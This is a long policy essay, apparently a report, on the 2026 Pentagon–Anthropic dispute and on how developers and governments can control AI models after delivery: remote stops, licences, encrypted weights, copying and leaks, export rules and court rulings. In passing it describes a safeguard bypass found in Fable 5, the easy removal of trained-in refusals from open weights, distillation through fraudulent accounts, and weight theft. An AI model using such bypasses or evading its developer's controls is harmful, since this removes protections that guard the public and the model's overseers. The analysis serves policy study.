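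Removal was still under way on 25 September, more than three weeks after the original deadline, according to the Associated Press story *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, published by myMotherLode. The delay doesn't reliably show how difficult removal is, because the California court had blocked some of the government's measures in March.

Hegseth had also told Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months, so the Department would keep using the product of a company it had just called a security threat. The war with Iran began within days. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction. Continuing to use the model was less reckless than Michael's memorandum made it sound, because the deployed model was static.

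An agency can roughly estimate its dependence on a supplier by comparing the time it needs to switch with the notice it will get. If switching takes 180 days and the supplier must give only 30 days' notice before ending the service, the agency faces 150 days without a working replacement. The Pentagon now has agreements with eight companies for classified work, which should reduce its dependence on any one of them. But a contract with a second supplier does not shorten the switch much unless the agency has already tested that supplier's model on the same tasks. The agency could do this at little expense by sending the model a small share of the daily work.

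### OpenAI keeps more control

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which planned to keep far more control over its models. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud and runs its own filters there. It also said it would not supply versions without safety training or install models on edge devices, which are computers in the field that can work without a link to a data centre.

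OpenAI's cleared engineers would work alongside the Department's staff, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The company could also end the contract if the Department broke its terms.

If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, the company has some power to detect certain kinds of use, change its filters, improve the system over time, block a request and end the service. Anthropic had none of these powers over a deployed copy of Claude Gov. OpenAI therefore has a fair case that its limits are "more enforceable", at least technically.

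Michael's fears also apply more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's. If OpenAI updated a classifier during an operation and it began to block legitimate requests, officers would face roughly what he had warned about. The Department could sensibly reply that OpenAI has little reason to interfere, since it accepted "all lawful purposes", but it would then be conceding that it was judging its suppliers' intentions more than their technical access.

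Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the harshest criticism in a leaked internal memo, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accusing OpenAI and the Department of lying about them. He wrote it hours after his company lost the Pentagon's business to a rival, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

Other doubts about the arrangement do not depend on a competitor's claims. OpenAI did not explain what a cleared researcher may do on seeing a suspicious request. Being "in the loop" could mean holding a veto or only answering technical questions. Ending the contract is so drastic that OpenAI would hesitate to do it over a single breach, especially in wartime. Part of the arrangement was probably still a plan when OpenAI announced it, because OpenAI was not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government used, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with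 the Defense Department*. No outsider has publicly confirmed how the safeguards work on a classified system.

### A supplier without a switch

Anthropic made a good defence by citing its lack of access to the model after delivery. A company that can't switch off a model can't threaten to do so during a war, and neither can a hacker who breaks into the company or a foreign government that pressures it. But the company also can't recall the model if it is defective or if a government customer starts using it against its own citizens.

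Some suppliers can cut off a government's access after delivery, as Microsoft did in September 2025. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. After an internal review, Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services that the unit was using. The newspaper also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first story, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

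People who fear state surveillance will see this event as a reason for suppliers to keep the ability to switch a model off, while defence ministries will more likely see it as a reason to run everything on their own networks. Both conclusions are reasonable, but a government that runs everything itself also gives up the supplier's help when something goes wrong by accident.

### A fault found after installation

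Suppose a defence ministry installs a model on a closed network to summarise 2,000 equipment inspection reports a day. Ninety days later, the developer is testing the same model on its own servers and finds that when a table of defects runs over two pages, the model leaves out everything on the second page without warning. One report in 200 contains such a table, so the ministry has been getting ten bad summaries a day.

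For customers on its own servers, the developer can add a program that joins the tables together before the model reads them, perhaps within a day. It could also switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 when the export controls arrived. For the ministry, the repair would go more like this:

1. The developer tells the contractor, if it knows which of its contractors installed that version. The warning needs a secure channel, because it also tells an enemy how to hide a defect.
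2. The contractor tells the ministry on the third day.
3. By the fifth day, the ministry's staff have set aside every report with a long table and are reading those reports themselves.
4. The developer trains a corrected model. Someone carries it across to the closed network, the ministry tests it, and it goes into service on day 60.
5. The ministry searches its logs for the bad summaries it has already used.

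By the fifth day the ministry has 950 bad summaries, 900 of them from before anyone knew about the fault. If the developer had shut the model off remotely at once, that would have prevented only the last 50, and it would also have stopped 1,990 good summaries a day until the repair was ready. If the ministry had no stopgap and waited for the new model, the number of bad summaries would reach 1,500.

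In a case like this, a remote switch is worth fairly little. The ministry gains much more from prompt notice, staff who can put a stopgap in place, and logs good enough to find the 900 old errors. It would gain even more by testing the model on long tables before installation.

If the model is an agent that can ground aircraft or send orders to suppliers, it could do irreversible harm in the two days before the ministry hears from the contractor. The safest precaution is to limit its permissions from the start, so that a person must approve any irreversible step.

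The ministry might also find the fault first. It can't send the developer secret inspection reports, so its staff would have to build an unclassified example that triggers the same error. Some faults are hard to reproduce without the original material, so the developer may have to send cleared engineers to the site. This would be easier under OpenAI's arrangement, because its engineers are already working with the Department.

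A commander might keep using a faulty model because the alternative is no model. That can be the right decision, and the developer is badly placed to judge it. In cases of deliberate abuse, however, the people who would receive the developer's warning may be the ones misusing the model, and on a closed network they also control whether it is shut off.

### Technical ways to keep some control

Engineers have already built most of the parts for a middle course. What is usually missing is an arrangement that both sides would trust.

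An expiring licence is the simplest way for a supplier to limit the use of a model after delivery. The program that runs the model checks a signed file with a date in it, and won't start once the date has passed. Engineering software has used such licences for decades, often on computers with no internet connection. For an AI model this is weak protection by itself, because anyone who can read the weights can run them with a different program that doesn't check the date. A customer that controls its own network can also set back the clock, unless the hardware has a protected clock.

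A licence like this makes the customer depend on the developer to renew it. If Anthropic had issued the Pentagon a 90-day licence on 1 February 2026, it would have expired on 2 May, four months before the removal period ended. Anthropic could have gained a great deal of bargaining power simply by not renewing it. The two sides could reduce that risk by leaving renewal codes with a neutral party, which would release them unless the developer had reported a serious fault. They would still have to agree on who decides what counts as serious.

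Encrypting the weights gives the developer stronger protection. The customer's machine must prove by attestation that it is an approved machine running an approved program before it gets the key, and it then decrypts the weights only inside protected hardware. Nvidia has sold AI chips with the necessary features since its H100 generation. In 2025 Google began offering Gemini for customers' own data centres, including disconnected ones, on Nvidia servers meant to protect both the model and the customer's prompts. This technology is mainly meant to prevent theft and snooping rather than to give the developer a veto.

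The developer's control over the model depends on who holds the key. If the machine must get the key from the developer each time it starts, the network is no longer closed, and the developer can stop the model by withholding the key. If the key stays inside the closed network, the customer can run the model indefinitely. A key sealed in the hardware with an expiry date is a compromise, but it again raises the problem of renewal.

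The developer also has to trust the chip maker and assume that the customer will not attack the hardware. That is risky to assume of a government, because an intelligence agency with the servers in its own building has the physical access that the TEE.fail attack needed, and plenty of time and money. Encryption also limits the customer, which can still test how the model behaves but can't have its experts examine the weights for signs of a backdoor.

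Stopping a model remotely is routine on a developer's own servers or in an ordinary cloud. A closed network is designed largely to block the outside connections that a remote stop requires. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, could solve part of the problem by letting the developer send in a signed stop order without letting secrets out over the same link. Many secure sites already use data diodes for other purposes. But anyone who stole the developer's signing key could shut down a military system whenever they chose, and no defence ministry is likely to accept that risk for a system it uses in combat.

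In 2024 a team at RAND proposed building controls into exported AI chips through "offline licensing", under which a chip would need a fresh licence to keep working. Buyers may object even if they only suspect such a feature. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and days later the company's chief security officer wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. Even a government that wants such controls in its exports would probably refuse to buy chips that have them.

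The National Law Review warned that, after the appeals court's ruling, the government could treat a software company as a supply-chain risk because it can cut off access for non-payment or push out updates. This gives American suppliers another reason not to build such controls, and a careful supplier might give up every power it has over a delivered model, including those that would help repair it.

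The customer mainly objects to a private company having the power to stop the model. A government could meet that objection by giving the power to an official of its own who does not answer to the unit using the model, such as the agency's inspector general. The developer could warn that official about a defect or suspected abuse, and the official could check the warning against the logs before acting. The unit could still override a stop while lives were at immediate risk, provided that it recorded its reasons and told the legislature afterwards. Although a president who can dismiss inspectors general could weaken this arrangement, it would need no connection to the supplier and no new technology.

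## Why software that can be copied is hard to oversee

An official who can stop a model on one network has no power over a copy running elsewhere. Governments have long supplied each other with dangerous equipment and kept some control over it afterwards, mainly by tracking each item, but tracking works much less well for a file.

### How the United States tracks the weapons it supplies

Governments that receive American weapons promise to use them only for authorised purposes, keep them secure and not hand them to anyone else, as The Intercept's *The State Department Isn’t Telling Congress* (2025) explains. They also need the State Department's written consent before transferring an item, disposing of it or changing its use.

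The Department of Defense checks these promises through a programme called Golden Sentry. It applies "enhanced" monitoring to sensitive items such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices. The service supplying an item enters its serial number in a central database, ideally before shipment. American staff in the receiving country count the items by serial number on arrival and once a year afterwards, and inspect the recipient's storage sites.

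War makes it difficult to keep track of military equipment. In June 2023, required inventories were overdue for 60 percent of the closely monitored items in Ukraine. According to the Pentagon inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), the overdue share was down to 12 percent by May 2024, after Ukrainian forces began reporting their own counts and American staff improved their procedures. Items that reached Ukraine through a third country were harder to follow, and 30 percent of them had no inventory data.

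By contrast, Noury (2025) reported for Defense News that the share of closely monitored items in Israel for which the Pentagon had records fell from 69 percent before the war in Gaza to 44 percent by November 2024, partly because the Pentagon was short of staff.

Officials are worse at following up violations than at counting. In *State Department Should Improve Investigations and Reporting of Foreign Partners' End-Use Violations* (2025), Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have broken the terms of a transfer. GAO also found that the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. For most of the other incidents, the department could not show that it had decided whether the law required a report.

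A separate State Department programme, Blue Lantern, covers weapons that companies sell directly. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it began checks on more than 390 exports or proposed exports in 82 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, and 27 percent of the cases it closed ended in a finding against the buyer or another foreign party. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate. Officials use a watch list to help choose which deals to check, so the failure rate for all exports is probably lower.

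This system is imperfect, but its managers can measure how imperfect it is. They knew roughly how many items they had sent to Ukraine, so they could report that 12 percent were overdue for a count. Nobody could calculate that percentage for a model, because the recipient can make more copies.

### Where the method fails for weights

| Step | Why it works for a missile | What goes wrong with weights |
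|---|---|---|
| Record a serial number | Each missile has its own | All copies are identical, so a fingerprint identifies the model but not the copy |
| Count the stock | A missile can be in only one place | An inspector can count the copies on show but can't rule out others |
| Approve transfers | A missile that the recipient gives away is missing at the next count | The original stays in place after someone copies it |
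| Confirm return or destruction | Nobody can fire a destroyed missile | Deleting one copy has no effect on the rest |

A developer can partly make up for the lack of a serial number by making tiny changes to the weights, different for each customer. If a copy leaks, the pattern of changes shows which customer's copy it was. But the pattern doesn't show how many copies exist, and further training can blur it.

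Making another copy of an AI model costs almost nothing. The Pentagon's inspector general put the price of a Javelin missile at $78,838, and a second one costs about the same. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second would move the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Real models are similar in size. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Moonshot stores each weight in little more than half a byte, so the file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Copying it would take about 21 minutes over the same link and about 35 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a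 second.

The size of the file containing a model's weights gives the developer some protection against theft. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than nine days to transfer out, and someone may notice. Anthropic included limits of this kind in the security measures it announced in May 2025. These limits do not restrict what a customer who legitimately holds the file can do with it.

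Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, they can often easily reverse the model's trained-in refusals. The altered file no longer matches the original's fingerprint, so an inspector who searched every disk in a ministry for that fingerprint would miss it.

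Export officials already monitor some things that can be copied. Blue Lantern covers technical data as well as weapons, according to the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring*, and the law behind it is meant to stop recipients from extracting technology by reverse engineering. But a copy of a model's weights is a finished product that needs only computers to run, whereas someone who copies the plans of a missile still needs a factory, materials and years of testing.

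### Four ways a capability spreads

A customer may keep its copy of a model after the licence ends, or the copy may leak. In January 2024 a model made by the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked the copy, which carried an identifying mark. No government is publicly known to have run a model after its licence ended, but an outsider would have little chance of finding out.

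Attackers could steal a model's weights from its developer even if no customer had a copy. In 2024 RAND listed 38 ways they might do so. There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, and the best-documented cases involve other secrets. In January 2026, for example, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and computing systems. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a theft leaves the original in place and the developer may not notice it.

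Deliberate release is much better documented. Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. It gave up control over the copies, which may suit a government that wants a model no supplier can change or take away, but everyone else can also use the model without the supplier's control. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

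A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, by collecting many of the model's answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. This technique is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers from more than 16 million exchanges. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the reason for the success of Kimi K3, Moonshot's model, but far from all of it. Nobody outside Moonshot can easily tell how much it contributed.

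A developer can guard against theft by improving its security, and can make imitation harder by verifying users' identities and limiting their queries. These measures do not affect whether a competitor publishes its own model.

### How far behind the open models are

Keeping a model's weights private protects a developer less the sooner someone else publishes an equally good model. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

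The gap between open and closed models grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Raschka points out that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. Earlier in the year, AISI had found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short, specific tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. In AISI's tests of models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

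Such comparisons may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The American government's testing body, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones.

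Even if open models trail closed ones by ten months, a government has little time. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network in every run. If the cyber gap stays at six to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with similar cyber abilities by May or June 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will keep up with the latest jumps in ability, so the 2027 date is a planning assumption rather than a forecast.

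### Does control after delivery fail?

The pessimistic argument is short:

1. To control a model after delivery, someone has to know how many copies exist and where they are.
2. Nobody can count the copies of a file.
3. So nobody can control a model after delivery.

The second premise is true once a customer can read the weights. Encrypted weights that run only on approved machines are a partial exception, as long as the hardware resists attack.

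The first premise is too strong. A developer would have to find every copy to withdraw a model completely, but repairing a fault in a ministry's copy or inspecting the logs of what officials asked it requires access only to that copy. Most agencies that sign a contract intend to keep it, so checks on the copies they declare are worth having. The argument does show that nobody can guarantee that every copy of a delivered model has been deleted, and that guarantee matters most when the customer is dishonest or a thief has already copied the model.

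For most people, a copy of one of the largest models is useless because running it takes scarce computing power. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and a configuration published by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla described the model as open but beyond the means of most people who have a copy.

But foreign governments and large companies can afford eight chips, and anyone can rent time on a model that somebody else runs. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A shortage of chips limits how many people can use a model at once, but it would not stop a small group from attacking one hospital.

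Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than most organisations could ever get. But once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, others need only pay to run it. Smaller models are improving too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

The second reply is that developers can sell access and keep the weights, as they already do with most of their best models. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), none of the flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released that month is available for download. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards than its public version, mainly to organisations it has verified.

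A firm that sells access to a model, rather than a copy of it, gives the customer nothing to keep and makes theft harder because fewer machines hold the file. People with access can still imitate the model, however, and this arrangement doesn't work for an agency that insists on running the model on its own closed network.

The lag matters even more here, because a developer that restricts a dangerous capability to vetted customers can keep it from everyone else only until an equally capable open model appears. In cybersecurity, that now takes about half a year. AISI describes the interval as time for defenders to prepare, and it can be valuable if they use it to find and repair weaknesses, but they don't always repair them fast enough. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before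 users had received the update.

The third reply, that old copies lose value, is most convincing when the concern is military or commercial advantage. A country that buys American fighter aircraft depends on the United States for spare parts, which gives the supplier influence that inspections could not. A developer has similar influence over a customer that wants its next model, but less if the customer can replace its old model with a free download that is only three months behind.

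Old copies of a model keep more of their value for doing harm. A model that can break into a poorly defended network today will still be able to do so in two years, even if better models exist by then, unless somebody improves the network's security.

### Export law: the copy or the access

Export controls were designed for things that cross borders, but when a developer sells foreigners access to a model on its own servers, only the prompts and answers cross the border. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) argues that neither firms nor governments clearly understand who is responsible for controlling such access.

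American export rules have a category for model weights, 4E091, but the Department of Commerce does not currently enforce it. Open-weight models have fallen outside it anyway, because nobody can contain a file once it is published. On remote access, Commerce told cloud companies in a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not in itself an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members did not think existing law clearly covered it.

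On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5 to the public. An Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported it to the government. On 12 June, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic that both models were subject to the Export Administration Regulations, according to Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026).

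The notice, as Harris and Cho quote it, required Anthropic to restrict access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The wording follows the concept of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as sending it abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It also objected that the same weakness affected models already on the market for months.

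Reddie allows that the complete shutdown may have served a political purpose. It also had a practical reason, since an online service doesn't normally know its users' nationality. The restriction seems to have covered even Anthropic's own staff. On 26 June the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and his letter expressly exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

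Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review of its security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The newspaper called the controls the first major use of American export law against AI models rather than chips.

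The episode is good evidence that controls on access can work quickly. Anthropic could cut off both models worldwide because its customers had never held the weights. Commerce could not have cut off an open-weight model by writing to its publisher. But the controls were crude, since American users lost access too, and the advantage they protected was short-lived. Raschka's figures imply that by 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release, anyone could download a model that outscored it on the general index.

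China took a different approach on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company would need permission to install such a model in a data centre in Dubai, but could sell customers there online access to it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) added that until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

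The two governments probably had different worries. In June, American officials restricted access because they feared what people might do with a model's answers. The Chinese draft mostly protects the technology from foreign competitors, who would learn more from having a model than from using it, though the commerce ministry also listed preventing misuse as an aim.

China's draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. That makes sense, since requiring a licence can't undo a file's publication. It also means the most capable open-weight models, which are Chinese, will probably keep reaching American companies.

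Some American politicians want to address this through the companies that use the models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) summarised their proposals to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models as an alternative. The chairs warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years.

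A rule about what contractors may use is easier to apply than a ban on copying, because a contractor has signed a contract and can lose business. The chairs are also right that removal gets harder with time, as the Pentagon found with Claude. But Claude's supplier knew which partners it had licensed. A company that downloads a model tells nobody, so the government would have to rely on each contractor to know, and admit, what its own software suppliers had built in. The government already has to do this under GSA's AI clause, whose rules on foreign origin cover models released as weights alone.

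### What happened when states licensed spyware

Governments have licensed dangerous, easily copied software for years. Companies such as Israel's NSO Group sell police forces and intelligence agencies software that breaks into phones. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, added the systems that deliver and operate such software to its control list. NSO needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry to export its product, Pegasus, and its customers promise to use it only against terrorism and serious crime.

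These licences controlled who could buy Pegasus much better than they controlled what buyers did with it. The Israeli ministry approved the customers but did not review each phone they chose to attack. In 2021 a group of news organisations reported that NSO's customers had targeted journalists, activists and politicians. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist that November.

Sellers have had more success when they were willing to act. Pegasus depends on NSO's continuing support, so NSO can cut a customer off. Court documents released in 2024, in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp, showed that it had cut off ten customers for abuse. Another spyware company, Paragon, stopped serving Italian agencies in 2025 after reports that its product had targeted a journalist and activists. Both companies had this power because they were still providing a service, much as Anthropic was in June,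 and they lost customers by using it.

No company can control who uses its software once the code leaks. In 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of data from the Italian firm Hacking Team, including the source code of its spyware. The security company F-Secure reported two years later that a group it called Callisto had used the leaked tools against military personnel, officials and journalists. Italy's export licensing could not restrict people who got the tools from the leak and never applied for a licence.

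Leaked spyware goes out of date because it gets into phones through particular flaws, and it stops working on updated phones once Apple or Google repairs those flaws. A model does not depend on a particular flaw that somebody else can repair, so leaked weights remain useful for longer.

Spyware is also easier to detect from outside than an agency's use of an AI model. It can leave traces on the victim's phone, which researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab have used to identify the product and, in some cases, the government likely to be behind it. If an agency used a model to compile files on people from purchased data, their phones would hold no evidence of it. A licensing authority for AI models would have to get evidence from the agency's records or from a supplier that could still see how the agency was using the model.

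## What a government can do to a supplier that refuses its terms

A government that cannot get the terms it wants from a developer can buy from someone else, which takes little justification. It also has powers meant for wartime shortages and for dangerous suppliers. In February 2026 the Department of Defense threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Days later it excluded the company instead, under two statutes. A court in California struck down one exclusion, and a court in Washington upheld the other.

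### The remedies, from mild to severe

| Remedy | Legal basis | What the government must show | The supplier's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to buy | Its general freedom to choose suppliers | That it followed the purchasing rules | A protest to the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Terminate for convenience | A standard clause in federal contracts | That ending the contract serves the government's interest | Payment for work done and reasonable closing costs; courts rarely intervene without bad faith |
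| Terminate for cause, or sue | The contract and the Contract Disputes Act | That the supplier broke a promise | Appeal to a contract board within 90 days, or to the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months |
| Debar from federal contracts generally | Federal Acquisition Regulation | Serious misconduct, or other proof that the firm is not a responsible supplier | Notice, a chance to respond and court review; usually three years at most |
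| Exclude as a supply-chain risk | 10 U.S.C. 3252 or 41 U.S.C. 4713 | In writing, that national security requires it and nothing milder is reasonably available | Court review; section 4713 adds notice and a right to respond |
| Compel supply | Defense Production Act | That the order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | Limited grounds for rejecting the order; immunity from customers whose orders it delays |

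The Department could have ended its dealings with Anthropic by terminating for convenience. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, wrote that the Department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. The government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law.

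The Constitution limits even the mild remedies. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their government work in retaliation for speech on public issues. Courts weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer, so the protection is not absolute.

A lawsuit for breach of contract would probably have failed, because Anthropic had refused to change its terms but had not refused to honour them. Ordinary debarment would have been a poor fit for the same reason.

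Cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from the products that other firms sell to the Department. If a subcontractor had built logistics software around Claude, that software would have stayed in use until the Department changed the subcontractor's terms or stopped buying it. A supply-chain exclusion can cover all such products in one decision. This helps a department with good reason to distrust a component, and it is probably the best argument for having such a power.

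### The threat to compel supply

The best-known power in the Defense Production Act lets the president give an order a priority rating, which requires a company to accept it and fill it before its other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's separate information-gathering powers to make AI developers report their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

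The Act is better suited to a shortage than to the dispute with Anthropic, in which the Department already had Claude but wanted different terms. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that no company should be able to defeat a wartime law by adding a condition to its standard agreement.

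The outcome might have depended on whether the limits were in the contract or trained into the model. The two disputed limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract, so the government would have been demanding a wider licence to a model it already had. If the limits had been trained into the model, Anthropic would have had to make a new model to remove them, and it could have argued more strongly that it did not supply such a model.

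Hegseth presented compulsion and exclusion as alternatives when he met Anthropic on 24 February. To compel supply, the government would have had to maintain that the country's defence needed Claude, whereas excluding Anthropic meant maintaining that using Claude endangered national security. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the threat to compel supply as evidence that the Department did not really fear sabotage, since the Act would apply to a company "essential to national security rather than a threat to it".

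The Department could reconcile the two positions by arguing that Claude's abilities were essential but Anthropic's restrictions were dangerous, so it had to have the model without restrictions or not at all. This argument makes sense only if the refusal itself is the risk, because a department that believed Anthropic might secretly corrupt its models would be unlikely to force the company to supply more of them. The argument therefore helps the government if the statute covers open refusals, but hurts it if the statute covers only hostile acts.

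### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Hegseth announced the government's decision in a post on 27 February but did not make the formal determinations, one under each statute, until 3 March. He wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a large military contractor, from hosting Claude for anybody. At a later hearing a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, conceded that the post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

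| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011, after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks through a USB drive | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The heads of the Defense Department and the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
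| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | None in the statute | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the need is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court, though the government can try to invoke a bar on review | Only the appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
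| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Every challenge under section 4713 must go to the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases about the same events. Section 3252's bar on review applies when an agency limits what it discloses about its decision. The bar appears to rule out any lawsuit, but a second Lawfare article argued that it might shield only the secrecy from review, not the designation.

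### The California ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The text concerns adversaries who subvert a system, and Anthropic had openly told the Department what it would not allow.

The Department's own conduct is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was an adversary. Its counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and the two usage limits were in force at the time. The Department's file identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026. Michael's memorandum explaining the risk bears that date, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the decision. After the designation, the Department kept negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

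After the government dropped its claim about remote access, its case rested on distrust of Anthropic, for which it cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This evidence hurt the government's case because Lin had to decide whether it was punishing Anthropic for its speech. She found that the government had retaliated, in violation of the First Amendment.

Lin also held in August that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the government acted, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by military contractors. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* reports that in an earlier ruling in March, she had called the president's order "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process". But in the August ruling she rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for agencies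 that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, explain that Judge Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation. Even Thayer, who backed the government, agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security.

### How training came to count as manipulation

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start, declining in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

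Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion for the court, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, upheld the exclusion. Its central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Section 4713 applies to "any person", not only to adversaries. It covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works and so "deny" or "disrupt" its use.
2. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to decline some tasks.
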